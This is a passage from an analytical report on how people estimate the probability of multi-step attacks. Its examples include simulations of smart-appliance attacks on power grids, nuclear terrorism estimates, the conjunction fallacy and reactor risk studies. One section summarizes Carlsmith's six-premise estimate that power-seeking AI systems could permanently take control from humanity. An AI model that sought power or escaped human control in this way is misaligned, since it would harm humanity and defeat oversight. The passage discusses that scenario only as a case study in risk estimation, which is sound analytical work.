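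The 2022 paper therefore reopens the question without restoring the 2018 numbers. Existing protections, when they work, seem to cope well with a clumsy attacker. None of the three teams tested a well-informed attacker on a full-sized grid, so it is still unknown whether the protections would cope with one. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) addresses another gap with an open-source simulator that includes the communication network as well as the grid, since frequency control and load shedding both rely on messages getting through.

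### What the simulations left out

Huang and colleagues showed the effect of a missing protection most clearly on the same nine-bus model that the 2018 team had used. They calculated the result of the same attack, a 15 percent rise in demand, in three ways. When they considered only the power flowing through the lines, one line was overloaded. When they considered only frequency, all three generators disconnected within seconds, causing a complete blackout. When they combined the two and added load shedding, the system cut off 15 percent of demand and kept every generator and line in service.

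Soltan and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their limitations section says that they had not fully considered existing controls, such as load shedding, and that their analysis of cascades "may only reflect the worst case scenario". A worst case is useful to know, particularly for someone designing defences, but it is not an estimate of how likely the outcome is. Readers may miss the caveat because it comes twelve pages after the 86 percent figure in the paper's introduction.

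Their two main results also came from unrelated grids. They tested line failures on the Polish model, which has about 20,000 megawatts of demand, but tested frequency on the nine-bus model, which has 315, because they knew of no large, realistic model that academics could use for frequency. In the line tests, they assumed that the frequency had already settled. On a real grid, the two effects happen together and interfere with each other, because a falling frequency triggers load shedding, which reduces the strain on the lines.

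Not all of the appliances suit the attack, either. Upsetting the frequency takes an abrupt jump in demand, but Soltan and colleagues note that some air conditioners need 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power. They add that other appliances respond faster and that line overloads don't depend on such exact timing. Still, a headline number of air conditioners may include some that are too slow to upset the frequency. The 2022 success rates come from two test grids, the larger of which has a demand of about 6,100 megawatts, less than a tenth of the demand in the 2019 model. A 91 percent success rate can't be assumed to hold on a much larger grid.

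All three teams assumed that the attacker already controlled the botnet. Soltan and colleagues cite Mirai as evidence that this is realistic. Shekari and colleagues do too, and argue that a future botnet of 150,000 high-powered appliances is "not unlikely". But Mirai's operators could use a camera anywhere in the world, while someone attacking a grid needs powerful appliances that are all connected to that grid. Soltan and colleagues concede that this might be much harder. The 8 million air conditioners in the 2019 simulation would make a botnet more than 13 times the size of Mirai.

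Researchers often assume access, reasonably, so that they can study one problem at a time, but each result then depends on its assumptions. The 91 percent figure applies only if the attacker has the botnet, has good information and faces a grid like the test model. If, for illustration, an attacker had a one in twenty chance of meeting all three conditions, the chance of a blackout would be under 5 percent.

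The last omission is the defenders. The 2019 and 2022 simulations include automatic devices that respond, but no people. During the attack itself this hardly matters, because a collapse that takes less than a minute leaves operators little time to do anything. They have much more scope beforehand and between attempts. *BlackIoT* was followed by work on exactly this. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to run generators so that a sudden change in demand overloads no lines, and to check in advance that operators could clear any overloads that did occur. Shekari and colleagues also expect that an attacker who keeps failing may give the botnet away, because owners would report faulty appliances or the electricity company would notice something odd. (Many tests of AI systems' hacking skills also lack active defenders, which a later section takes up.)

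The appliance attack has reached only the second level of the five-level scale from the start of this report. Researchers have broken into smart thermostats and other home devices, but the blackout has happened only in simulations. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but they did it by attacking the power companies' own systems, as Huang and colleagues describe. Those blackouts are good evidence that someone may want to attack a grid, but they provide little evidence about whether household appliances would be a practical way to do it.

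### Ten steps at 90 percent

Even a complete and accurate list of steps can overstate the danger, because a long chain is much less likely to succeed than any single step. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time. The chance of getting through the first seven steps is already less than half.

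| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a ten-step chain to work nine times in ten, each step has to work about 99 times in a hundred. Few laboratory demonstrations come close to establishing that success rate. A team that succeeds on its fourth weekend, as the MD5 researchers did, has shown that a step is possible but learned little about how often it works.

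The table also shows that small differences in the reliability of each step can greatly change the result. Most people would struggle to say whether a step they had seen work a few times was 90 or 95 percent reliable, yet over ten steps that difference raises the chance of success from 35 to 60 percent. A forgotten step can matter even more. If the list omits an eleventh step that succeeds one time in five, the 35 percent falls to 7 percent. Load shedding was an omission of this kind in the grid dispute.

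A chain with a 35 percent chance of success is still not safe to ignore, especially if the attacker can try again. Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also understate the danger if an analyst lists many obstacles and treats them as independent. The next section covers that error.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Most readers of a threat report judge whether a sequence of events sounds plausible rather than multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Adding a step can make the sequence sound more plausible even though it makes the whole less likely.

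The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983). They gave 142 students a short description of Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85 percent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that people judge how well each statement fits Linda and report that as its probability.

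Expertise did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how probable they were in particular patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for whom shortness of breath would be typical and partial paralysis very unusual. On average across several such problems, 91 percent of the physicians ranked the unusual symptom combined with the typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements about Linda, 36 percent made the error.

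The experiment closest to threat analysis took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high even though the second scenario required more to happen.

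The invasion had this effect because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a question about a man picked at random for a health survey. They asked students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58 percent wrongly chose the second. When the age was instead that of an unrelated man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29 percent. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to judge whether an effect would follow from a cause than whether both will happen, and that the first judgment raises the second.

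Each step in an attack chain explains the next, so a reader who agrees that an attacker with 8 million air conditioners could disturb a grid may come away thinking that such a disturbance is likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, because scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. The appendix to *BlackIoT* shows how persuasive a scenario can be. It retells the 2003 blackouts in North America and Italy and sketches how an attacker might have started each one. The blackouts are solid evidence that cascades happen despite the protections, but adding imagined attackers to the story provides no further evidence.

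Critics have mostly objected to the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that in everyday language it can also mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. Someone who has just read a description of Linda will reasonably assume that it matters to the answer, and it matters only on one of those looser readings. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. On this view, those students gave a sensible answer to a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical explanation.

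The objection that people read "probable" as "plausible" is a serious one for the Linda experiment, but it is weaker against some of the others. In one, Tversky and Kahneman never mentioned probability. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. The extra green made it look more typical of the die, and 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose it. The forecasters in Istanbul also had to answer in percentages, which makes that misreading less likely.

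The forecasters' result has a different weakness. Each group saw only one version of the question, so some of those who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that they hadn't considered. They would then be sensible to raise their estimates, and the mistake would lie with the group that hadn't thought of Poland. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth. Similarly, a detailed attack chain can teach a reader about a real danger and still make it sound more likely than it is.

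Both sides agree that the error becomes rarer when people think about numbers of cases. In another version of the heart attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of students gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25 percent did when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that it removes the ambiguity, since "how many" has only a mathematical meaning.

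Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but the resulting paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), did not settle it. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect again with Linda and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains it, but they found no effect with a second character, James. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, in an entry also titled *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The fallacy seems to be real but inconsistent, and its size depends a good deal on the story and the wording.

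For an analyst, the exact cause matters less than the remedy, which takes little work. Only 11 percent of students made the error on the survey question when they worked with numbers of men and had to estimate how many were over 55 before estimating the overlap. An analyst can do the same for an attack chain by imagining 100 attackers who try to black out a grid, then writing down how many would assemble the botnet, how many of those would have good enough information, and how many of those would get past the load shedding. The numbers will be guesses, but none can be larger than the one before it.

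## When does a list of obstacles understate the danger?

Starting with 100 attackers and counting how many remain after each step keeps us from judging a chain more likely than any of its steps. But a long enough list of obstacles will bring the count close to zero for almost any attack, even one that is quite likely to happen. The count comes out too low when attackers who get past one obstacle also tend to get past the next, when they can try again after failing, or when they can go around whatever stopped them. The debate about nuclear terrorism illustrates this well because several analysts have multiplied the probabilities of getting past each obstacle and published their inputs.

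### One in a million, or one in nine

John Mueller, a political scientist and prominent sceptic about nuclear terrorism, counted twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to get past. With an even chance at each, the group would succeed about once in a million attempts, and with a one in three chance, about once in 3.5 billion. Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* sets out how much would have to go right for such a plot, gave an example in which terrorists with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten obstacles would succeed 11 percent of the time.

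Levi's figure is more than 100,000 times Mueller's higher one, mainly because Levi assumes an 80 percent chance of clearing each obstacle and Mueller assumes 50 percent. Going from ten obstacles to twenty at 80 percent each divides the group's chance of success by about nine, to 1.2 percent. Lowering the chance per obstacle to 50 percent divides it by another 12,000. Both men were using round numbers to illustrate a point, since nobody has data on how often terrorists clear such obstacles.

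According to a Wilson Center summary, Levi argues that making each stage slightly harder can reduce the total risk a good deal. If the chance of clearing each of his ten obstacles fell from 80 to 75 percent, the chance of clearing all ten would fall by almost half, to 5.6 percent.

Matthew Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) reached a much more alarming estimate than Mueller's. Bunn used a form of event tree, a diagram that follows an initiating event through its possible outcomes, with a probability at each branch. He assumed that two groups were capable of an attempt and that each had a 30 percent chance of making one in any year, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade.

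In the model, a group can try to acquire a weapon or the material for one in four ways. Bunn estimated how likely the group was to choose each way and how likely that way was to work, multiplied the two, and added up the four results, which came to 20 percent. (Adding is correct here because each attempt uses only one of the four.) He then allowed a 40 percent chance that the group could turn what it had acquired into a working bomb, and a 70 percent chance that it could deliver and detonate it:

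- One attempt: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 percent
- One year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4 percent
- Ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 29 percent

People often quote the 29 percent beside Mueller's one in a million, but the 29 percent covers a decade and Mueller's figure covers a single attempt. The table makes all the estimates comparable. Mueller and Levi gave figures only for one attempt, so the numbers in their other columns are based on Bunn's assumption of six attempts in ten years.

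| Estimate | One attempt | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 20 obstacles at one in three | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 5.8 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| Mueller, 20 obstacles at 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| Bunn, with the chances of acquiring material and building a bomb halved | 1.4% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Bunn, main example | 5.6% | 3.4% | 29% |
| Levi, 10 obstacles at 80% | 11% | 7% | 49% |

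Rather surprisingly, Levi's example is about twice as pessimistic as Bunn's, although Levi was stressing how hard the terrorists' job is.

Specialists mix up these units too. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that expert estimates of the annual probability of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two. (They also argue that nobody can meaningfully quantify this risk, a claim the next section takes up.) But neither figure is annual. The low one is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt, and the high one is a 2004 estimate by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison for the following ten years. The gap between them is more than a billionfold, and putting both on a ten-year basis narrows it by a factor of only six, so most of the disagreement must come from somewhere else.

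Some of the gap between the two estimates comes from how finely each analyst divided the attack. Mueller had twenty obstacles, while Bunn had three stages, with success rates of 20, 40 and 70 percent. An analyst using Mueller's list would have to give the terrorists about an 87 percent chance at every obstacle to reach Bunn's overall 5.6 percent. An analyst using Bunn's three stages would have to put the chance at each at about 1 percent to reach Mueller's one in a million. Few people would give attackers such a high chance at something they had called an obstacle, or such a low one at each of three broad stages. The number of steps an analyst chooses can therefore determine much of the estimate before the analyst looks at any evidence.

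Bunn's estimate is also sensitive to how often groups try. He knew of only three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years. If there were no others, he reckoned, each group's yearly chance of trying would be 10 to 20 percent, and his model would then put the chance of an attack within the decade at 11 to 21 percent. He used a yearly chance of 30 percent because he assumed that a substantial number of attempts went undetected. He described his inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. No attack occurred in the ten years after his article, but this is weak evidence against his estimate because his model put the chance of no attack at 71 percent.

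### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, describes a "multiple-stage fallacy" in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely. The estimate becomes tiny because the analyst has listed many stages. People who do this may believe they are being careful, because they have learned to beware of the conjunction fallacy.

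Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2. When Yudkowsky wrote about the article in March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and he went on to win the nomination.

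Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the candidate has passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth and later stages should be higher. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was still picturing the Trump of August 2015 when he judged the later stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to make this adjustment seldom adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

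People are also reluctant to assign high probabilities. In March 2016, prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance of getting through the last two stages at 74 percent. Yudkowsky suggests that this meant roughly 90 percent for one stage and 80 percent for the other. Without the markets, a forecaster who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident, particularly to anyone who had read about how common overconfidence is. If nobody will assign a stage much more than 50 percent, adding stages pushes any overall estimate towards zero, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can always think of another stage.

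The remaining mistake is to assume that every listed stage has to happen, when there may be another way to reach the goal. Yudkowsky doesn't think this did much harm to Silver's estimate, but he says he has often seen it elsewhere.

One election cannot show that 2 percent was wrong, because things with a 2 percent chance do happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August 2015. Trump's position in March is better evidence. Silver's figures implied that Trump, after surviving four stages, would still have only a 25 percent chance, while bettors put it at 74 percent.

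Yudkowsky was much ruder about a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he had said so in a footnote. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them far less likely than the main one. He conceded that his first version had so many catch-all categories for "other" failures that those alone came to 75 percent. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully take them in.

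A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big and successful business, and in that case somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. An analyst would have to work out effects like this for every later step, and Kaufman's model had about thirty steps.

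Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses use it constantly to predict how many people will get through each step between first contact and a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the overall rate, though businesses can measure each step on the people who completed the one before. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions down all the time. Others disliked the label because it lets critics dismiss an estimate just for having several stages, without finding anything wrong with it.

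Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since his probabilities were conditional. Yudkowsky objects to what people put into the formula, and a reader has to check those inputs case by case.

The same habits can make a danger look too large. Suppose an analyst lists ten routes to a disaster and gives each a 10 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. At 5 percent each it is still 40 percent, and to get it below 10 percent the analyst would have to give each route a chance of about 1 percent. Someone who avoids extreme numbers will therefore underestimate a long chain and overestimate a long list of alternatives. Treating the routes as independent also makes the total too high if they share a condition, like the three that worked only when the museum's guard was asleep.

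### Carlsmith's six premises

This argument has carried over into the debate about whether AI systems might one day take control from people. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

- People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a cost they can afford: 65%
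- They have strong reasons to do so: 80%
- Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use: 40%
- Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do great damage: 65%
- The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%
- Losing control in this way destroys humanity's long-term prospects: 95%

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5 percent. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and found 5 percent much too low. He objected to the style of the argument as well as to particular numbers, and he put his own estimate above 77 percent. The six probabilities would have to average about 96 percent to give a product that high.

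Two of Yudkowsky's three complaints apply only weakly here. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, and he said that scenarios outside his six premises would raise the total somewhat. The remaining complaint, that people are reluctant to give high probabilities, is harder to rule out. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the result from 5 to 12 percent, and most people could not say with confidence whether such a premise has a probability of 40 or 50 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. But his middling numbers may reflect what he believed about each premise rather than timidity, and a critic who thinks a premise deserves 95 percent has to argue for that.

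In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that a good outcome requires several things to go right, and that failure at any one of them is enough for disaster. This is a fair way to set out the problem, but it can overstate the danger, because anyone who won't go above 80 or 90 percent for each requirement will end up predicting disaster.

### Shared causes, repeated attempts and substitutes

How much difference do these errors make? Three invented examples give an idea.

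Multiplying the odds of passing each obstacle understates the danger when success at all of them depends on a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose a tester tries each of an attack's twenty obstacles on a fresh random sample of attackers, and half of each sample gets past. Multiplying gives about one in a million, as it did for Mueller. But if one attacker in ten is an expert who clears any obstacle 95 percent of the time, and the other nine clear it 45 percent of the time, the average at every obstacle is still 50 percent. An expert gets past all twenty with a probability of 0.95^20, or 36 percent, and the others almost never do. The chance for a randomly chosen attacker is a tenth of that, or 3.6 percent, which is nearly 40,000 times the tester's estimate.

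The test results were accurate, but each obstacle stops more of the weaker attackers, so those who reach the later ones are mostly experts. The chance that an attacker who reaches an obstacle will get past it is 50 percent at the first, 79 percent at the fifth and 94 percent at the tenth. Shared causes other than skill, such as money or an accomplice like the thief's friend on the museum staff, would have a similar effect. Dependence can also work against the attacker. The safe-cracker's trolley, for example, helps with the safe but may make the gallery harder to cross.

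A low chance of success per attempt may not be reassuring if a determined group can keep trying. An attacker with an 11 percent chance per attempt, as in Levi's example, has a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and a 68 percent chance in ten. Repetition hardly matters with Mueller's one in a million, since even a hundred attempts would raise the odds only to one in 10,000.

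Assuming independence is the weak point here too, but this time it can make the danger look too large. In the example with the experts, if ten different attackers picked at random make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 31 percent. If a single attacker picked at random makes all ten attempts, the chance is only about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten that attacker isn't an expert and will keep failing. Attackers may also learn from a failure, which raises their chances next time, or alert the defenders, which lowers them.

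The same caution applies to risks that build up over the years. In a 2018 article published by NDU Press, Allison, drawing on the investor Warren Buffett, points out that a 10 percent chance of nuclear terrorism each year makes an attack almost certain over fifty years. This is correct if the true rate is 10 percent every year. But someone may say 10 percent because they can't tell whether the rate is 20 percent or practically zero. If they think the two equally likely, their fifty-year estimate should be about 50 percent.

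A list of obstacles can understate the danger when it leaves out other methods an attacker could use to get past a blocked step. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with one known method that works half the time. The attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If every step also has a second, equally good method to try when the first fails, each step works 75 percent of the time and the whole attack works 5.6 percent of the time. With a third such method for each step, the attack works 26 percent of the time. An analyst who listed only the best-known method for each step would then have underestimated the chance of success by a factor of more than 250. These figures assume that the methods fail for different reasons and that the attacker has time to try them all, and for many real steps neither will be true.

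Substitution also reduces how much a defence lowers the risk. In Bunn's model, groups choose the most productive of the four ways to acquire material in 30 percent of attempts, and it works 30 percent of the time. If defenders blocked it completely and the groups that would have used it gave up, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 17 percent. If those groups instead switched to another way with a 20 percent chance of success, the risk would fall only to 25 percent.

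Real attackers do switch methods. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations instead, and these attacks killed as many civilians. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes the defences and chooses or changes the route accordingly. Engineers developed event trees for machinery, where reinforcing a pipe does not change the failure rate of the valve next to it. Downes and Hobbs complain that the usual versions cannot represent an adaptive adversary. Bunn noted that groups act opportunistically and choose whatever method seems most likely to work, but in his model the analyst has to enter those choices as fixed numbers.

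### Missing branches

An analyst has to think of substitutes to allow for them, and people are bad at noticing what a diagram leaves out. The classic evidence is a set of experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. They used fault trees, which engineers draw to show how a system can fail, much as an attack tree shows how an attacker can get in.

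The researchers' main fault tree showed why a car might not start. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many failures out of 100 each branch would account for. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named causes removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted failures from the missing causes under "all other problems".

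| Cause (failures per 100) | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
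| *What "all other" should have been* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

The people with the first shortened tree put 14 failures under "all other problems" when they should have put about 47. The figure would have been 12.8 if the missing causes (starting systems, ignition systems and vandals) had not existed and the remaining causes had kept their relative sizes, so these people answered almost as if the missing causes weren't there. The second group did a little better, but still put fewer than 23 failures where there should have been 61.

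Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing, although they almost certainly knew that cars have ignition systems. They did not think of the missing causes while looking at a diagram that seemed complete.

Some of the effect may be reasonable. A person who sees no branch for the ignition might file a worn spark plug under "other engine problems", and can reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. Neither explanation accounts for much of the result with the first shortened tree, where "other engine problems" rose by only four failures in 100 and most of the missing share went to the battery and the fuel system, which have nothing to do with vandalism. But the second explanation may well apply to readers of a threat assessment, who have even more reason to trust the expert who drew the diagram.

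The researchers also found that a cause seemed more important when they split its branch in two. A long list of routes can therefore make a risk look larger than it is, even if every route on it is real. An analyst who splits a building's side door into two entries, "side door" and "side door, at night", will probably give the pair more weight than the single entry had, while readers will give almost no weight to a skylight that nobody included.

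Having a second analyst draw the attack tree independently, then comparing the two trees, is probably more useful than warning that a list may be incomplete. The warning doesn't much help someone who can't think of what is missing. If a route appears on only one tree, the other analyst was treating it as impossible by leaving it out.

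## Can anyone calculate the probability of an attack that has never happened?

Engineers can estimate the probability of some accidents that have never happened, because the separate failures that would cause them happen often enough to be counted. The probability of an attack is harder to estimate, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and targets it. People who assess terrorism and hacking have argued for almost twenty years about how much of the engineers' method applies to attacks.

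### Reactor accidents

When American engineers first tried to calculate the risk of a meltdown, no large commercial reactor had ever had one. By 1978 the largest reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 100 chance of melting down in any year, a country with a hundred reactors would average one meltdown a year. Even at that rate, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no meltdowns in 300 reactor-years, so the operating record was barely enough to rule out such a rate.

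The parts of a reactor have a much longer record of failure. Engineers count how often valves stick, pumps stop and emergency generators fail to start. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a calculation based on such counts, the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the study took three years and cost $3 million, and some officials hoped it would prove that reactors were safe.

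The study used event trees to follow accidents forward from an initiating event, and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system was to fail. As an invented example, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in twenty years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in fifty. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses both outside and emergency power once in 50,000 years.

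But generators can share a fault, such as dirty fuel. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, they fail together about one time in 420, and the plant loses power about once in 8,500 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The thief's friend on the museum staff poses the same problem. WASH-1400 did not handle common-cause failures well.

In 1977 the NRC set up a committee of seven, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the study's method sound but much of its execution poor. They could not tell whether its probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, though they could not say by how much.

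Lewis and colleagues' harshest criticism concerned the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. The study team had upper and lower estimates that differed by a factor of a million, and used their geometric mean, which is a thousand times the lower estimate and a thousandth of the upper one. The critics called this "most deplorable" because the lower estimate had no relevance to the real probability. Averaging the two gave a precise-looking answer, though the team had very little evidence.

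Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study gave operators almost no credit for improvising, though they had done so during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* later argued that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. But it also put the margins of error at 13 times too small, which tends to support the committee. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study with experience, an electricity industry report described the margins as perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

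The NRC accepted the committee's findings and told its staff to be cautious with the method. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. NRC historians point out that WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as important contributors to meltdown risk, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect those findings. The study had identified the right weaknesses, even though nobody could rely on its totals.

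### A storm in Iowa

Lewis and colleagues also wanted the NRC to study real incidents in which part of an accident had already happened. In the summer of 1979, the agency set up its accident sequence precursor programme to do this, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an incident that could have led to core damage if more things had gone wrong.

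NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how reviewers read 100 to 200 incident reports from power plants each year and discard about 85 percent. For each remaining incident, an analyst marks whatever failed as failed in a computer model of the plant, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculates the chance that the incident would have ended in core damage. An incident generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, as "important" at one in 10,000 and as "significant" at one in 1,000. For the Browns Ferry fire, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, the calculated chance is about 40 percent. The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002.

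The storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 is a good example of an important precursor. Winds of probably almost 130 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Both emergency generators started and kept the cooling systems running. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power came back after about 25 hours, and the reactor core was never damaged.

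NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 100 percent because the loss had happened. It also treated the strainer as clogged, a fire pump as out for maintenance, and outside power as unavailable for at least 12 hours. The remaining failures kept their usual probabilities, with some adjustments for the plant. The model then added up the probabilities of every combination of failures that would have damaged the core.

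| What else would have had to go wrong | Chance in 10,000 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail, and so do both high-pressure cooling systems | 2.3 | 35% |
| Both generators fail, and operators cannot vent the containment building | 0.9 | 15% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable backup generators | 0.6 | 10% |
| Both generators fail, and operators do not declare a long blackout | 0.5 | 7% |
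| All other combinations | 2.2 | 33% |

These central estimates add up to about 6.5 in 10,000. Allowing for uncertainty in the failure rates raises the average to 8 in 10,000, with a range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. Inside Climate News' *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country* reports that this event was one of only two important precursors in the United States between 2015 and 2024.

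Even for a known plant and a known storm, much of the estimate depends on judgment. The model assumed that portable pumps and generators could have helped, though nobody used them that day. No reliable failure rates existed for this equipment, so the analyst assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. The probabilities of human error in using it were placeholders, and multiplying them by five more than doubles the result.

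Without credit for the portable equipment, the chance of core damage rises to 78 in 10,000. This is not a rival estimate, since the analyst had good reason to give some credit. But it is almost four times the top of the published range, because that range covers uncertainty about the model's numbers but not about what the model should include. Treating the range as the limits of reasonable belief would be the mistake that Lewis and colleagues warned about in 1978.

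Precursors are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. Analysts can use each one to test a model against a real event, and it may show them a combination they had not thought of. In computer security, defenders can similarly study blocked intrusions to see how far the attacker got. However, they see only the attempts they detect, while a nuclear plant has to report its failures. The NRC's programme is not a direct model for attacks either, because it does not evaluate security-related reports.

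### When the attacker chooses

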